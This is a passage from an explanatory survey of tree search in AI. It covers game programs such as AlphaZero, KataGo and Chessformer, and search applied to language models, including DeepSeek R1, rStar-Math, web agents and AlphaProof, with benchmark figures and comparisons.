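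Suppose τ² is 0.01, β is 0.1, and two moves each appear to be 0.2 better than average. The first has an error variance of 0.09 after one visit, and the second has 0.01 after nine. Their weights w are 0.1 and 0.5, so the formula multiplies the first move's prior by 1.22 and the second's by 2.72, before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

On 9×9 Go, averaged over five training runs, this formula gained 107.8 Elo over Gumbel AlphaZero. The lead rose to 277 Elo when the network also predicted a value for each move, replacing the single average that unvisited moves had shared. Adding the same predictions to the original Gumbel AlphaZero made it weaker, possibly because its formula gave them as much weight as the more reliable values from the search.

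"Optimal" in the title refers to a specific mathematical objective. To derive the formula, Oren and colleagues assumed that errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, and they replaced uncertain advantages with their expected values. The formula always raises the expected result calculated from the estimated values. As with Gumbel MuZero, this is a real improvement only if the estimates are good enough.

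### Self-play chess on eight GPUs

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess program from random weights in two and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. The training took 480 GPU-hours, while AlphaZero's self-play games for chess took about 45,000 TPU-hours, though the comparison is rough because the chips differ. The network has 6.32 million parameters and learned from 3.25 million games.

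The program had an estimated rating of 1,658 Elo without search and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move, which took just under five seconds. In its hardest match, it won 25 games, drew 56 and lost 19 against Stockfish 13 limited to 200,000 positions per move. Stockfish 8 searched that many positions in about three milliseconds in DeepMind's main match with AlphaZero, so the program's rating does not place it near the strongest engines.

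Braun kept PUCT and trained on visit counts. The budget rose from 300 to 800 simulations per move during training, so that the weak early network produced games quickly and the stronger later one got better targets. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so even 300 simulations average eight or nine per legal move, well above the budgets at which visit counts fail most clearly. At 600 simulations, though, the search agreed with a 10,000-simulation search on the best move in only 72.4% of positions.

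Several attempts to save simulations did not help. One followed KataGo in searching a quarter of the moves fully and the rest briefly, and took policy targets only from the full searches. With 150 simulations for a brief search and 600 for a full one, the brief searches used 43% of the budget but produced no policy targets. Another method stopped a search when further simulations seemed unlikely to matter. It skipped about 14% of the search but sped up training by only 3%, because the games were generated while the network trained.

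Braun also trained a network to predict how many simulations each position needed. For about the same total budget, this produced visit distributions closer to those of a deep search than a fixed budget would have. Yet programs trained on them were roughly 60 to 100 Elo weaker. Almost 9% of the positions received only an eighth of the normal number of simulations, and their visit counts stayed close to the network's priors. Braun thinks the programs were weaker because such targets, though accurate, add little to what the network already predicts.

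## How much a trained network gains from search

AlphaGo Zero uses search during training to find better moves for its network to imitate, and during play to improve on the network's choice of move.

Silver and colleagues measured the benefit in play by entering AlphaGo Zero's 40-block network in their final tournament without search, so that it always played the move with the highest probability. It rated 3,055 Elo. The full program, which searched for five seconds per move (roughly 20,000 simulations), rated 5,185. Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. That figure can't be checked in practice, and Elo estimates over such a wide gap depend on the programs in between. Still, search took AlphaGo Zero from slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui to the strongest Go program of its time.

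The rating of 3,055 also reflects the benefit of training on search results. AlphaGo's policy network, which learned from human games, rated only 1,517 without search. (The two ratings are on different scales, but the scales are close, since the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui rated 3,140 on one and 3,144 on the other.) The newer network design accounts for part of the difference, so training on search results explains less than the full gap of about 1,500 points.

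### The same network with and without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made a similar comparison in chess. They ran AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with the policy output alone, with the value output alone, and with a search of 400 simulations. They also tested each version on 10,000 puzzles.

| | Policy alone | Value alone | 400 simulations |
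|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Elo | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela, Elo | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Leela, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

A program that chooses moves by value alone has to compare the positions after all its legal moves, which amounts to a search one move deep. This one-move search accounts for 215 of the 693 points separating AlphaZero's policy from its full search. Leela's network, which is stronger, gained only 566 points from its full search. A perfect network would gain nothing, so the benefit should shrink as networks improve, but two networks are too few to show how fast.

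The benefit also depends on the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested trained MuZero networks with different amounts of search. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger with more search time, up to 10 seconds per move. In Atari games, the average score rose only slightly with longer searches, levelled off at about 100 simulations and then fell a little. Even with a single simulation, which means following the policy network, MuZero played well. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the learned model is less accurate in Atari than in Go, and that the policy had by then learned most of what search could add.

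Schrittwieser and colleagues also separated the benefit of search during training from its benefit during play. In Ms. Pac-Man, networks that trained with more simulations per move learned better. All were tested with 50 simulations, so the difference must have come from the training data. The paper's supplement compares play with and without search at each stage of training. Search helped throughout in both games, but much more in Go than in Ms. Pac-Man.

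### Exchanging training for search

If training and search both make a program stronger, a developer can reach the same strength with more of one and less of the other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He used the program MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of this size, as a fixed point for the ratings.

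With 64 nodes per search, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo, until the network approached perfect play. A player with twice its opponent's compute therefore won about two games in three. Jones noticed that the odds would be the same if each player drew a number of random numbers proportional to its compute and the player with the highest one won, though he said this might be a coincidence.

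Jones then gave the 9×9 networks search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the compute during play, down to a tree of one node. This surprised him at first, because play seemed to need much less compute than training. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

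A program is trained once but searches on every move, so the more games it will play, the longer it should train and the less it should search per move. If Jones's trade-off between training and search holds, a program reaches a given strength with the least total compute when all its searches together use about 85% as much compute as its training did.

The exchange rate between training compute and search comes from a small game in which a network can learn perfect play in under three hours on one GPU. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found a similar relation between training compute and Elo in Connect Four and Pentago, but that result does not cover how training trades off against search. In chess, several groups have tried to build programs that play without search.

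### Chess without search

The largest network Ruoss and colleagues trained is a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network used in language models. It takes a text description of a position and one legal move, and estimates the player's chance of winning after that move. The program repeats this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate.

This program still depended on search, because search had produced its training data. Ruoss and colleagues took the positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in them for 50 milliseconds each. This produced 15.3 billion labels and took the equivalent of about 24 years of computing on a single processor.

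In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2,895 against humans but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offered several explanations. Humans resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes avoid losing. The two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do.

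When several moves all had a winning chance near 100%, the network could not distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and it sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves if both programs rated all of them above 99%. In their tournament, the network rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data.

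In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) got better results from a smaller transformer designed for chess. It has a separate input for each of the 64 squares, and the strength of the connections between squares changes with the position, so it can follow how pieces move. Its training data also came from search, through Leela's self-play games with 600 nodes per move. Like AlphaGo Zero, Leela trains its policy output on visit counts, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes.

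| Network and method | Elo | Puzzles solved | Billion operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Chessformer, policy | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, value after each legal move | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Leela's older convolutional network, policy | 2,096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Leela's older convolutional network, value after each legal move | 2,168 | 92.5% | 249 |

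Playing by policy alone, Chessformer was 278 points stronger than Leela's older network. Inside the full Leela engine, the gain was somewhat over 100 points. The conditions differed, but the smaller gain would make sense if search had already been correcting some of the older network's mistakes. Leela won three TCEC events with Chessformer networks, including one Cup in which it beat Stockfish in the final.

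Some researchers call these networks grandmaster-level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because the ratings come from fast online games or from tournaments between programs, and nobody has tested the networks in long games against strong humans. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports a 5–0 result against a human rated just over 2,100, but that is far below grandmaster strength.

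The lack of search hurts a network most in puzzles with a forced mate. Miłosz and colleagues tested the Chessformer network on mates of increasing length and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the mate. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. A short alpha-beta search would find most of these mates.

Visit counts are also an imperfect target for a network that will play without search. They record how the search divided its effort, while such a network needs its first choice to be right. The training games also come from a stronger player, so they leave out many positions the network reaches on its own. Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained Chessformer further on games it played against itself without search. To keep it from settling on a single line of play, they penalised it for dropping moves that the original network had rated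 highly.

After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained 16.6 Elo, with a margin of error of 8.3. This estimate is probably a little too high, since Miłosz and colleagues picked the best of many settings. The best version's puzzle score rose from 93.9% to 94.7%. Another copy, trained only on puzzles, reached 96.8% but lost 258 Elo, so a high puzzle score is weak evidence of playing strength. Search during play still helps these networks much more than the further training did. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, 400 simulations added 566 Elo to an earlier Leela network.

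*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that two full engines, Stockfish and Leela, had ratings of 3,652 and 3,444 on a public list in April 2026. The list uses a different scale, so these ratings can't be compared directly with Chessformer's 2,374.

### Adversaries that beat KataGo

Elo ratings measure how a program does against opponents that are trying to play well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. The training resembled AlphaZero's, but the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. In its search, the adversary drew KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy network. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it learned to win.

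The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones are hopeless. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed while those stones were still on the board, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search.

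When KataGo ran just eight simulations per move, this adversary's winning rate fell to 15%. The mistake is only two passes away from the end of the game, so even a tiny search can reach the true score. (A costlier adversary that simulated KataGo's whole search still won 88% of the time.)

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary. This adversary lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group and surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The adversary then captures the ring and wins.

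| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimated that with 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Their test with 10 million simulations used the version of KataGo without the rule against early passing. The adversary they trained to beat KataGo plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Human experts learned its method and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several top programs.

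The table implies that KataGo gained about 375 Elo against this opponent from 2,400 times as much search, or 33 points per doubling. At that rate, it would need around 300 million simulations per move to win half its games.

Search can correct an evaluation only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates properly, or the end of the game. If half of the simulations at each node follow the main line, 4,096 simulations reach a depth of 12 moves and 10 million reach about 23. If the capture of the ring is 30 moves away, almost every leaf is a position where the network still evaluates the ring as safe. These errors are all in the same direction, so averaging does not cancel them as it cancels isolated ones. The priors probably make this worse, because a policy network that has learned to treat the ring as safe is unlikely to give the rescuing moves a high probability.

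Self-play had not removed the weakness, because both sides use the same network. If that network rates the ring as safe, neither side is likely to attack it, and the position hardly ever appears in the training data with the right result. Some idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training had not come close to that. The problem is not limited to KataGo. Wang and colleagues cite work by Timbers and others, who trained an opponent that won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero running 800 simulations per move.

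KataGo's developer tried to remove the weakness by adding positions from the attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tests the retrained networks. An adversary with some further training won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 simulations. In February 2024 the developer added positions from newer attacks. The next adversary learned to make a larger, more oblong ring, and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 simulations. The networks and adversaries differ, so these rates do not measure progress exactly. They suggest that the training made the attack harder without teaching KataGo the general rule, which a human player learns from a few examples.

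### Moves, values and endings in language

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. A tree search can use these probabilities as priors. Its moves can also be larger than a token, such as a line of reasoning or an action on a website.

| Move | Prior | Value of an unfinished line | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
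| Token | The model's probability for the token | A trained value model | End of the text |
| Reasoning step | A few steps sampled from the model | A trained value model, or the share of sampled continuations that reach the right answer | A final answer |
| Proof step | A few steps sampled from the model | A prediction of how much of the proof remains | A complete, checked proof |
| Agent's action | A few actions sampled from the model | A model's judgement of the progress so far | A finished task |

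Treating each token as a move makes the tree enormous. With 100,000 possible tokens and an answer of 1,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 sequences, compared with about 10^360 in Go. Using whole reasoning steps as moves makes the tree much shallower, but there is no list of legal steps. The search can consider only the steps the model generates, so if the right step is not among them, more simulations of the same few candidates will not find it.

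Board games avoid this difficulty even when a language model plays them. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on games written as text. Given a position and a move, it writes out the next position, the legal moves and their values. The search derives its priors from these values and needs no separate program for the rules. If the model produces badly formed text, the search gives that node a value of minus infinity and avoids it. In chess, this search reached grandmaster level while considering about 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. The training values for chess came from Stockfish, a far stronger evaluator than is available for most reasoning problems.

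Schultz and colleagues also taught the model to write a small search tree as part of its answer, with no outside program running the search. They trained it on minimax trees up to three moves deep. The model's play improved steadily as it wrote larger trees.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt

In its January 2025 report on the model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek described trying to apply AlphaZero's training loop to reasoning in ordinary language. It prompted the model to divide its answers into steps, used MCTS with a trained value model to find solutions, and trained both models on the results. DeepSeek limited the number of continuations at each node to control the size of the tree, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. Every step of the search also depended on the value model's evaluation of partial answers, and DeepSeek found that model hard to train.

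DeepSeek concluded that MCTS could improve a trained model's answers when it had a good value model, but that improving the model through repeated training on its own searches remained a major challenge. R1 instead learned from complete answers, with rewards based mainly on whether the final result was correct.

A simple example shows how much search depends on the value model. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. A single attempt succeeds 11% of the time. Two separate attempts use 20 steps, and at least one succeeds 20% of the time. A search can instead use those 20 steps to sample two candidates for each step and keep the one that the value model prefers. The table shows how often the search then solves the problem, depending on how often the value model picks the right candidate when only one is right.

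| Value model picks the right step | Search solves the problem |
|---|---|
| 90% | 47% |
| 66% | 20% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 30% | 5% |

A value model that is right two times in three is no better than trying twice, provided that someone can check both answers. One with random outputs wastes half the compute. A value model with a systematic error, such as KataGo's misjudgment of rings of stones, can make search worse than a single attempt without search.

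### Where tree search has helped language models

In the same month as DeepSeek's report, Guan and colleagues at Microsoft published *rStar-Math* (2025), in which the loop did work for mathematics. Their model wrote Python code with each reasoning step, and the search discarded steps whose code failed to run. They scored each step by how often it led to correct final answers, and trained the value model to tell good steps from bad ones rather than predict exact scores. After four rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 90.0% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, up from 58.8%. This gain combines the effects of training and search. The method also needed problems with known answers and steps that a computer could run, which many kinds of reasoning lack.

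*OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses tree search only to collect training data. The usual method, PPO, samples whole answers and adjusts the model toward those with better results. If good answers are rare, a limited sample may contain none. *OPTS-TTPO* uses search to return to promising points in earlier answers and sample new continuations from there. The current model still generates all the new text, so the search decides only where to branch.

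However, branching distorts the sample. If three continuations share one beginning, counting each one fully gives them three times the weight they would have in separate answers. Lu and colleagues therefore gave each a weight of one third. In a test with 15 extra continuations per branching point, the error in the training direction stayed near 0.125 with such weights but rose to 0.49 without them. Choosing where to branch after seeing the results introduces another bias, which the weights do not remove.

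With the same number of sampled answers as PPO, the method raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points across four Qwen3 language models. In Atari it beat PPO in 34 games, lost in 22 and tied in one. None of the trained models used search in these tests, so the gains came from better training data. They are modest, and much smaller than the effect that search had on AlphaGo Zero's training.

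Agents that act on websites raise a different problem, because a search has to return to an earlier state to try another action. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024), Koh and colleagues did this by resetting the site and repeating the earlier actions. They used best-first search rather than MCTS, and it raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate on a set of web tasks from 18.9% to 26.4%. Resetting is slow and sometimes impossible on a real website, because an agent cannot take back a sent email, for example. A program would need an accurate model of the site to search safely, and MuZero's results in Atari suggest that an inaccurate model limits the gains from longer searches.

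### AlphaProof and exact checking

Formal mathematics comes closer to a board game. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024 and described in *Nature* in November 2025, searches for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A position is the list of statements that remain to be proved, and a move is an instruction that simplifies or transforms one of them. The network proposes instructions and estimates how many more the proof will need. Lean carries out valid instructions exactly and rejects invalid ones at once.

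The search tree needs one change for proofs. An instruction may split a statement into several parts that all need a proof, so the search values such a position by its hardest part. Averaging would let several easy parts outweigh an impossible one.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. People first translated the problems into Lean, and the program took up to three days, while the contestants had nine hours in all. AlphaProof spent part of that time on further training. For a difficult problem, it generated many variations, searched for proofs of them, and learned from those it found before searching for a proof of the original.

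DeepSeek also had correct answers to compare with in training, but a correct answer can follow from faulty steps, and a wrong one does not show which step failed. Lean checks each step. AlphaProof still uses a learned estimate to choose where to search, and errors in that estimate can delay finding a proof for days. Delay is their only effect, because AlphaProof can keep searching and accepts a proof only after Lean has checked it. KataGo, by contrast, has to choose a move before the game shows whether its evaluation was right.
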